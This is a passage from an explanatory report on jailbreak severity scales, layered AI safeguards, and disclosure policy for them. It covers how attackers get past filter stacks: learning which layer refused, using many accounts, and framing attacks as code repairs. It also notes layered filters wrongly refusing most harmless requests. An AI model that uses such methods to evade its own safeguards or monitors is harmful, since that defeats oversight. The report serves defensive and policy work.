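This approach makes sense because a developer with limited staff should prioritize repairing the jailbreaks that add most to what attackers can do. But it requires agreement about what other tools can do, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass would put it at or near CJS-0, while the US officials' account would put it near the top of the scale. The scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed, but it would not have settled who was right.

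#### Publicity as part of the score

Anthropic's draft gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the safeguard and the technique are unchanged. The draft has no score for how much the developer has published about the safeguard.

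Public knowledge can also lower a jailbreak's level. If attackers can get the same result from a public tool, the jailbreak's capability gain is smaller, as with Log4Shell. A jailbreak scores highest when the method is widely known and nothing else achieves the same result.

Counting publicity in the score makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because hundreds of people may already be using a public technique. The score is less suitable as a measure of how strong a safeguard is. A developer could keep it low by requiring whoever found the technique to keep it secret, without repairing anything, and it would jump when somebody leaked the technique. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests adding a second score that assumes the technique is public, so that readers can see how much a low first score depends on secrecy.

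#### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it. The Forum kept the four factors under slightly different names. It grouped capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood.

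| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts | 3: roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one specific action or target |
| Zero for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure |
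| Final rating | Sum of four scores, which graders may raise but not lower | Severity plus likelihood, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |

The new top score for capability gain is easier to test, because a developer can run the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on a copy without safeguards. But unless graders give enough weight to the comparison with existing tools, the score may treat weak and strong models alike, even though removing every restriction from a weak model is less dangerous than removing half of them from a strong one.

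The change to discovery is probably an improvement. As Tom's Hardware describes it, whether a technique scores zero depends on what an attacker would need to find it, regardless of whether the reporter has kept it secret. Public knowledge still counts, since a technique that anyone can look up gets the full three points.

The Forum also says that ordinary security practices should deal with a jailbreak rated zero, though it can still do harm. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings until it has finished this work. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so they don't apply to most of FAR.AI's findings, which concern weapons.

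The Forum compares a jailbreak with everything else an attacker could use, including models with weaker safeguards. If a poorly defended model will already do a task, a jailbreak that gets a well-defended model to do it scores low for capability gain. The score fairly reflects how little the jailbreak adds, but it also means that one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks found in its competitors' models and give those competitors less reason to fix them quickly.

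## Defence in depth

Testers eventually get past most safeguards, so developers rarely rely on one. Defence in depth means using several different safeguards, so that one failure does not give the attacker everything. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains the idea with James Reason's "Swiss cheese model" of accidents. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

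If a developer runs the same filter twice, wording that gets past the first copy will get past the second. The second copy protects against a server crash, but not against an attacker. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists two separate requirements from the nuclear industry: redundancy, which means having backups, and independence, which means that a "common cause failure" can't defeat several layers at once.

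AI safeguards can share many causes of failure. Two filters may be trained on the same examples or run on the same underlying model. A single switch may also turn both off, just as a ransomware gang can use one tool to disable every layer of some security products.

### What a layer is worth

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

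0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this multiplication as its only argument for layering, and objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds.

Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all three layers in 5% of attacks, and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Out of every 100 attacks, 5 exploit the shared weakness, and each layer misses another 5 of the remaining 95. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

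0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times as many as before, although a test of any single layer would give the same result in both cases.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if layers are independent | With the shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

Once the developer has two layers with this weakness, adding more stops almost no additional attacks. An attacker also gains little by removing one. If three layers were independent, removing one would let through ten times as many attacks, but with the shared weakness the attack success rate rises only from 5.01% to 5.3%. Even an attacker who knew exactly how to switch a layer off would do better to look for the shared weakness.

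Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one attack in ten is so well disguised that each layer misses it 91% of the time, and each layer misses only 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. But three layers together let through about 7.5%, even if their errors on any given attack are independent, because nearly all of their misses are on the same disguised attacks.

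### Whether real layers fail together

For two layers that examine the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10%, this comes to 1% + *ρ* × 9%. Independent layers (*ρ* = 0) let through 1%, and layers that always fail together (*ρ* = 1) let through 10%.

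Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real layers fail together. Each layer checked actions that an AI agent proposed to take on a computer, such as deleting a database, before they ran. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested the layers on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
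| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges both missed the same action nearly five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Pairing judges from different companies helped little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a consistent result from Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs written by twelve AI models. In their comparison, combining five models by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

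Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that the combined judges had let through, so the stack as a whole did not improve.

The rule layer missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions that its rules weren't written for, so it was not simply better than a judge. A layer that fails independently but misses half of all attacks only halves the number that get through. Yang found too few joint failures to prove that the rules and judges were independent, and no attacker in the experiment adapted to the defences.

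A safeguard's reported miss rate also depends on what its developer counts as a success. One of Yang's judges often returned "review", which passes the decision to a person. The judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those answers count as catches, but 9.8% if they count as misses because nobody is there to review them. An AI provider that lists human review among its layers should therefore say how many cases its staff can handle.

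Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who knew about them, on each of two older and fairly small open-weight models. They measured how far the failures of each pair of safeguards overlapped, and compared this with the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. No pair differed measurably from that baseline, so the experiment gave no sign that any two safeguards failed independently. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

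Adding up the results for single layers also gave a misleading estimate of how the whole stack would perform. More attacks got through than the estimate implied, and the stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests rather than the expected 60%. Layers can add to each other's wrongful refusals of honest users even when they don't add much protection. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to consider how well controls work in combination.

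### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

An attacker who fails can try again. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts gets past *n* independent layers that each miss a share *p* of attacks:

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*.

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together stop 999 out of 1,000 on average, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A fourth independent layer of the same quality would cut that chance to about 10%, and the attacker would need 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

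The provider can also limit the number of attempts. If a monitor detects the failures and staff close the account after 20 tries, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). This works without improving the filters, because the attacker no longer has time to find their gaps. Lohn calls this a delay strategy. The layers only have to slow the attacker down until the defender finds and removes him.

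Closing accounts after 20 blocked requests works well only if the other layers are already good. If a weakness shared by those layers lets 5% of attempts through, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. The limit can also harm honest users. A biologist whose ordinary questions keep triggering a filter might reach it in a week, so staff have to distinguish her from an attacker before closing her account.

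These figures assume that the attacker has only one account. If he can open more, he gets another 20 tries with each.

| Accounts | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 10 | 200 | 18% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 98% |

The attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. Closing his accounts delays him by about four hours if a new one takes five minutes to open, but by 50 days if an identity check makes each one take a day. Most of the protection therefore comes from how hard it is to replace an account. A provider that can tell when several accounts belong to one person can also close them all together.

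*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much account closure delays attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer tells its red-teamers when it would have banned them, because real bans would interrupt their search for weaknesses. It then adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use, which would presumably include buying stolen accounts.

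The example developer also repairs its safeguards every 24 hours, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market once a novice could afford them. These measures help stop attackers from using jailbreaks that others have discovered, which account closure does not do.

Clymer and colleagues built the example around novices with less than $30,000 who need weeks of help to cause large-scale harm. They acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few answers are enough. Closing an attacker's account achieves little if he already has the answers he needed.

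### Hiding which layer acted

The calculations above assume that attackers learn nothing from failure. Lohn also considers an attacker who can keep getting past a layer once he has worked out how. He then fails about

*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

times on average before he is past every layer. For three layers that each miss 10%, that is 27 failures, or about 30 attempts including the successes, compared with 1,000 for someone who has to get past all three by luck. At 20 tries per account he needs two accounts instead of 50. If staff only close his account and don't repair the layers he has already beaten, he carries on where he left off. Lohn assumes that the defender does repair them, using its records of the attack.

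To work through a stack in this way, an attacker needs to know which layer stopped him. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report that STACK, an attack designed for layered safeguards, succeeded on 71% of weapons-related requests against a test system that had stopped every conventional attack. They advise developers to:

- make all refusals look alike and take the same time, so that nobody can tell which layer acted
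- keep the models they use as filters separate from publicly available ones
- test the whole stack against attacks designed for several layers

Keeping filters separate from public models means attackers don't have a copy to practise on. It also helps the layers fail in different ways, because two layers built on the same public model will probably make many of the same mistakes.

When McKenzie and colleagues prepared the attack on one system and used it on another that gave them no feedback, it succeeded 33% of the time. The missing feedback can't be credited with the whole drop, because the attack also had to carry over to an unfamiliar system. The test system's models were probably smaller than a commercial system's, which made the attack easier, but the researchers let it refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial provider could accept.

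#### Obscurity or sound design

Concealing which layer stopped a request differs from concealing how a filter works, although it looks like security through obscurity. A provider could publish the whole design of its stack without telling anyone which layer stopped a particular request. The layer varies from request to request, so learning it once doesn't expose the system permanently. Login pages similarly report that "the username or password is wrong" without specifying which. Concealing the layer is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that the stack would still be adequate if the information leaked.

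That condition is hard to meet. In the example above, a leak cuts the attacker's work from 1,000 attempts to 30. A developer who is comfortable with 1,000 attempts but not with 30 is relying on obscurity and needs stronger layers. The information is also less secure than a cryptographic key, because an attacker may be able to infer it. For example, if an answer breaks off, the attacker can guess that an output filter stopped it.

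Preventing such inferences makes the service slower. An input filter can refuse almost immediately, while an output filter has to wait for some of the answer. To make their refusals look alike, the provider has to delay the quick ones and hold back each answer until the filter has checked it, so users can't read it as the model writes.

Fable 5's visible switch to another model reveals some of this information, because an attacker can infer that a filter acted and not the model's own refusal training. Anthropic accepts this for the sake of honest users. An outright refusal creates less of a conflict, because the provider can admit that it blocked the request and explain how to appeal without naming the layer responsible.

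### The layers developers combine

Timm and colleagues date the current layered defences to 2025, when Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of its own in July. Both companies now combine refusal training with text filters, classifiers on the model's activations, account checks and later monitoring. These layers use different information, so they are more likely to fail for different reasons than several filters applied to the same text.

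Timm and colleagues recommend a similar mix. They also suggest monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer, since a harmful plan may appear there in plain language even if the answer is encoded. They would also train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't talk the model out of its rules. They advise against relying on text filters alone, because attackers can often get past them by rephrasing.

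It is hard to say how good a stack has to be. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards work or how they compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, which runs the leaderboard of jailbreak prices, proposed a minimum in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards.

The Minimal Standard specifies attacks that a model should withstand and leaves the choice of layers to the developer. It covers the same subjects as the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably elicits usable help in these subjects. The standard also covers combinations of the listed jailbreaks.

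Version 1.0 of the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a stack of safeguards could meet it and still be weak against the step-by-step attacker in Lohn's calculation. Timm and colleagues accept that passing doesn't show that a model is secure. They argue that failing is more informative, because it means people can break the model in ways other developers already prevent.

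*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That seems reasonable as a minimum, although an official badge might lead buyers to think that any model that passed was safe. The announcement also calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is fair for the listed attacks, since two of the four models FAR.AI tested resisted every attack it tried, but it is too optimistic about attacks in general, since government testers have found universal jailbreaks in well-defended models within hours.

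FAR.AI says that developers can meet the standard with methods that are already public. The two models that resisted its attacks come from companies that have described their layers of safeguards in some detail. These safeguards evidently don't need to be secret to stop common attacks, but FAR.AI used fixed attacks, so its results don't show what a patient attacker could do with the same descriptions.

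### Public weights and public designs

Publishing a model's weights weakens a stack of safeguards far more than publishing the stack's design. In the table, a public design means attackers know every rule, threshold and layer, but don't have the passwords or the weights of the model and its filters.

| Layer | If the weights are public | If the model stays hosted and its design is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
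| Refusal training | Users can remove most of its effect | Keeps working |
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training text | Works until someone supplies the material | Works until someone supplies the material |
| Filters on text | Work only if the user runs them | Keep running, but attackers can plan around the rules |
| Classifiers that read activations | Work only if the user runs them | Keep running, and are hard to rehearse against without the parameters |
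| Identity checks and account closure | Gone | Keep working, since attackers still need new accounts |
| Later monitoring | Gone | Keeps running, but attackers can avoid what triggers an alert |

Developers who release a model's weights can still layer defences to some extent, for example by combining filtered training text with tamper-resistant refusals. But attackers can then make unlimited attempts, so the figure for 20 tries does not apply.

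On a hosted model, disclosure weakens the layers of defence but does not remove them. Suppose that publishing the design doubles each layer's miss rate from 10% to 20%. Three independent layers then let through 0.8% of attacks, eight times as many as before, and an attacker's chance of success in 20 tries rises from 2% to about 15%. This is a serious loss, but a single secret layer that misses 10% would give the attacker an 88% chance in the same 20 tries. Three published layers are therefore still much better than one secret layer, provided that they fail independently.

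The layers that fail most independently aren't always the ones that work best once attackers know about them. In Yang's experiment, adding fixed rules to an AI judge helped more than adding another judge, but Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Only the judge could then catch the action, and the judge alone missed 10.5% of harmful actions, compared with 1.3% for the judge and rules together. A developer who uses such rules has good reason to keep their text private. For the most dangerous actions, the developer could instead deny the agent permission altogether. An agent without the password to a database can't delete it, no matter how the attacker words the request or how much he has read about the defence.

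## What developers should publish about their safeguards

Being open about a safeguard involves several separate decisions. Announcing that a biology filter exists gives an attacker almost no help, but publishing the filter's parameters lets him test wordings in private for as long as he likes. People in computer security have argued over such decisions for decades, and researchers disagree about how far the lessons apply to AI.

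### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, because the attacker has to work that out first. They object to relying on it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to build a perfect safeguard, so every safeguard has flaws.
2. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and attackers may find it by themselves.
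3. Outsiders who can study a safeguard find flaws that its developer missed. Publishing these pushes the developer to repair them and teaches other developers what to avoid.
4. Openness therefore leads to stronger safeguards over time.

Cryptography supports the third premise well. NIST, the American standards agency, runs competitions for new cryptographic standards and requires every candidate to be fully described in public, so that researchers anywhere can try to break it. Companies rely on this public testing even for products whose wider design they keep secret.

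Hall and colleagues also describe how organisations used to publish anonymised records, such as Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers showed that they could identify people. Later work produced differential privacy, a precise mathematical way to reason about some of these risks, but nobody could recall the records already online. Developers can't recall published details of their safeguards either, so a developer who is unsure about a detail can wait and publish it later.

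Publishing details of a safeguard achieves little if nobody examines them. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's point that open source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix flaws promptly. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the tests that outsiders would need to run, which stops honest researchers but not attackers. Hall and colleagues would reply that companies should permit this research. In earlier decades, software companies often threatened researchers with legal action, but many now pay them to report flaws.

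Customers can benefit when developers publish details of their safeguards, even if nobody finds a flaw. Security engineers write threat models, which set out what a system protects against and what it doesn't. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have paid less attention to what their systems don't protect against. A bank that knows its chatbot's filter doesn't screen for fraud can add its own check.

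Hall and colleagues also describe ways AI differs from other software. Training data shapes how a model behaves, so outsiders can't fully analyse the model without that data, which may be private. A flaw can also affect people nobody would think to warn, such as those whose personal details a model has memorised.

The most important difference for filters is that publishing a metric, a number that developers train a system to optimise, makes it easier to game and can therefore make the system less useful. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. They leave the conflict unresolved because outsiders also need the metrics to understand the system. They do not think that openness requires a developer to publish every detail.

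### The case for withholding

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that these points hold for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

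Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the customs of his own field, computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. They argue that it helps defenders only if they can find a good remedy and have the means to spread it. Many kinds of AI misuse are hard to remedy because the weakness is in everyday human habits. For example, criminals have used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively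 conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the non-security benefits of openness, such as economic growth.

They were writing about research that people could misuse, but their argument can be extended to safeguards because, in their framework, knowledge of a defence can help someone attack it. They give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so that they could study it. When the researchers removed the articles their own detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of a filter can likewise screen their own requests and send only the ones it misses.

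Withholding details of a safeguard can still help even if capable attackers, such as states, would find them anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a developer has to consider all attackers, including the less capable ones. The form of a disclosure can also matter as much as its subject, because some attackers who couldn't use a technical description could run working code. Suppose that 1,000 people want to get past a filter. Ten could find a certain weakness themselves, another 200 could use it if they read a technical description, and 600 more could use it if they had working code. Publishing the description raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 210, and publishing the code as well raises it to 810.

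Another objection is that a provider can update a hosted filter for everyone at once, like a website, which Shevlane and Dafoe treat as an easy case for that reason. But a quick update helps only if the provider has a good repair, and it may not have a complete one. The researchers who got past Fable 5's filter asked the model to fix faulty code, and Anthropic can't block all such requests without making the model useless to programmers.

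The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because in both, the answer depends on context. The case for publishing a fact is stronger when outsiders would use it to improve the safeguard or protect themselves, and the case for withholding it is stronger when its main use would be to tailor an attack to the defence.

### Six facts about a safeguard

| Fact | Use to an attacker | Use to everyone else | Who should have it |
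| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That it exists | Little, unless it works silently | Explains refusals, and tells customers what protection they have | The public |
| What it covers | Some, because it shows the gaps | Large | The public, in broad categories |
| How well it tested | Some, because it shows which model is weakest | Large | The public, with the test conditions |
| Its threshold | Little without the scores | Little beyond the error rates | Testers and regulators |
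| Its parameters | Very large | Some, mostly for research | Selected testers, through controlled access |
| Its unrepaired weaknesses | Very large | Large for those who can repair or avoid them | Affected developers first, and the public later |

A developer should disclose that a safeguard exists, because anyone whose request it blocks will find out anyway. Silent monitors are a harder case, because they may catch more people if they aren't expected. Users still have a strong claim to know that programs or staff may read their conversations. The developer can announce the monitoring without revealing what triggers an alert.

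A list of what a filter covers also reveals what it leaves out. An attacker can find a gap without the list by sending a request that falls into it, but a customer with no reason to send such requests may never notice. Withholding the list therefore hurts customers more than attackers. A published list can still be too detailed. "Chemical weapons" is a useful category for a customer, whereas a list of 500 families of dangerous chemicals could give an attacker ideas and let him look for any the developer forgot. Testers should get the long list, because they can report what is missing.

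Test results help buyers and regulators compare products. They also help an attacker choose the weakest one, although attackers can learn that from each other. The greater danger is that a developer publishes only the good results. Suppose a filter has an even chance of passing any one test, and the developer commissions ten independent tests. The filter has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of passing at least one, so a single published pass would be almost no evidence that it works. A developer should report how many tests it commissioned and all the results, though it may have to delay the details of a failure until it has fixed the problem.

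The threshold is the easiest of the six to withhold, because few honest people need it. A customer who learns that a filter blocks everything above 0.7 can't tell whether that is strict without knowing how the filter scores requests. The customer needs to know what share of harmless requests the filter blocks at that setting, and what share of harmful ones it misses. Developers can publish both error rates without revealing the threshold.

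A safeguard's parameters help attackers more than any other design detail, because attackers can use them to practise in private. Researchers could use the parameters too, but they can do much of the same work on a hosted copy if the developer shows them the scores and doesn't close their accounts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* already gives accepted participants free access to a model for red-teaming. A developer who releases a filter with an open-weight model has to publish the filter's parameters, because people can't run it without them, and has to assume that attackers will study them.

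Information about a weakness the developer hasn't fixed is the most useful to attackers, but it is also useful to other people. The developer can warn people about the weakness without publishing instructions for exploiting it. For example, disclosing that a filter is less reliable in long conversations lets a hospital limit the length of its patients' chats, and it helps an attacker much less than a transcript of a successful attack would.

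### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of which cyber uses its filters should block and which they should allow. Much of the list covers "dual use" work, which can serve both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malicious software | Block everything |
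| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Research on publicly visible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to a break-in, analysing malicious software | Allow, although some errors will occur |

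The list describes what the filters are meant to block and allow, but not how they classify requests. A security team can learn from it that Fable should help investigate a break-in but not run a penetration test, and arrange another tool for the test in advance. If Fable blocks an investigation like the one at Hugging Face, users can complain and cite the list as evidence that Anthropic meant to allow it.

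Attackers can also see that repairs are in the benign category, which might encourage them to present an attack as a repair. This probably revealed little to skilled people like the Amazon researchers, but it could help a novice who hadn't thought of it.

Anthropic also lists activities that its cyber filters don't cover, including scams that involve no malicious software, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. It says that separate filters block some of these and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. A fraudster can therefore learn that the cyber filters don't cover such scams, but neither he nor a bank can tell whether another filter would stop Fable from helping with them.

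The list describes only intended behaviour, which Anthropic may change, so readers need test results to know how often the filters are correct.

Anthropic publishes its system prompts as well, and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them. This is sensible because every conversation begins with the same instructions, so one successful extraction would reveal them to everyone, and a safeguard that depended on their secrecy would be weak. Publishing them lets users see what the company has told the model to do, while the filters' rules and thresholds stay private.

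Like Anthropic, OpenAI discloses which safeguards exist and reports some test results in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but describes only in outline how the filters decide. Anthropic's list is unusually detailed about the ordinary security work that its filters will block.

### Redactions and the full version

Two sets of rules now limit how much the largest developers can keep from the public. One is a California law, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). The other is the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

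| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Signatories whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" |
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the framework and of a report on each model, where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
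| Permitted reasons for removals | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason allows | The publication rule doesn't require one |
| Full version | The developer must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office gets it, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |

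Either set of rules would let a developer withhold a threshold, a filter's parameters or an unfixed weakness. Both also let developers withhold information for commercial reasons unrelated to attackers. Swire warned that organisations tend to hide more than is good for society, so it matters whether anyone can check their reasons.

Under the EU code, the AI Office can check what developers say about their safeguards. Its copy of the report on a model has to describe every safety measure and its limitations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers normally deliver the report by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith, they can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Developers also have to keep a more detailed description of the safeguards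 for at least ten years, and the AI Office can request it.

California relies more on the developer's own explanation. If a company says it removed a passage on public-safety grounds, readers at least know that something is missing. But the clause on redactions doesn't name any official who receives the full text. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. These are separate documents, so they don't show what a company cut from its public ones. The attorney general could presumably seek the full text in a legal case, but a routine check would find problems sooner.

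SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company can therefore leave out how a filter works, but it would take a legal risk by publishing a false description to mislead attackers.

Giving officials the full version creates another copy for someone to steal, and a regulator that holds many companies' reports is an attractive target. California gives access to the confidential summaries only to staff who need them. The EU code lets developers deliver their reports through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. Officials could inspect the most sensitive details, such as a filter's parameters, on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

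### Coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks

Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure as a compromise between publicizing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. Hall and colleagues define it as a process in which the finder tells the developer privately, then publishes after a delay that allows time for a repair. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to hurry.

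Anthropic accepts private reports through several routes. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, and researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes.

Other developers should hear about a jailbreak next, because one that works on one model may work on several. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. This is a lot of work for the finder, who may not have access to every model. Some companies also have no channel for reporting jailbreaks.

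Governments may learn about a jailbreak late or not at all. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, but none of the law's four definitions of an incident would cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody uses. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents, and reports must cover any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These rules, too, apply mainly after harm occurs. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to future models, according to Quartz (2026). That access would let officials find some jailbreaks themselves before release.

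Flaws in ordinary software are often kept private for about a month before disclosure, according to Aaron Gokaslan, who reproduced GPT-2 with another student and was interviewed by Shevlane and Dafoe. There is no settled period for jailbreaks, and Hall and colleagues say AI researchers are only starting to develop disclosure processes.

Suppose a jailbreak works on three hosted models, whose providers need 2, 10 and 40 days to fix it. If the finder publishes on day 2, attackers can use the method on the second model for eight days and on the third for 38. Waiting until day 40 avoids this, but secrecy becomes less useful with time because attackers may discover the method themselves. If they have a 1% chance of doing so each day, the chance that they have found it by day 40 is about 33%, and customers wouldn't know to be careful. A 30-day deadline would leave the slowest provider exposed for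 ten days, but that provider might also work faster because of it.

If the method also works on an open-weight model, no delay in publishing it is long enough, because people will keep using old copies of the model. The finder could instead publish the kind of weakness and how often the attack worked, and give the attack's exact wording only to developers and trusted testers.

The problem is much smaller before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that invited researchers to attack filters the company hadn't yet deployed publicly, so it could fix flaws before users depended on them.

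A repair may not be final, even on a hosted model. A software patch can remove the faulty code so that the same attack always fails, but retraining a filter only changes how it scores requests, and an attacker can try related wordings or repeat the old one. If Anthropic's repaired filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. The repair works best if the provider also closes the accounts of users who keep trying.

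Some jailbreaks may not be quick to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets graders raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Publishing such a jailbreak at a fixed deadline would give attackers a method that still works, but keeping it secret indefinitely would leave customers relying on a safeguard the provider knows is weak. The provider could instead limit the affected capability to vetted users until it has a fix, and tell everyone else why. It should also keep each reported jailbreak and retest it on every new version of the model or filter, since retraining can undo an earlier fix.
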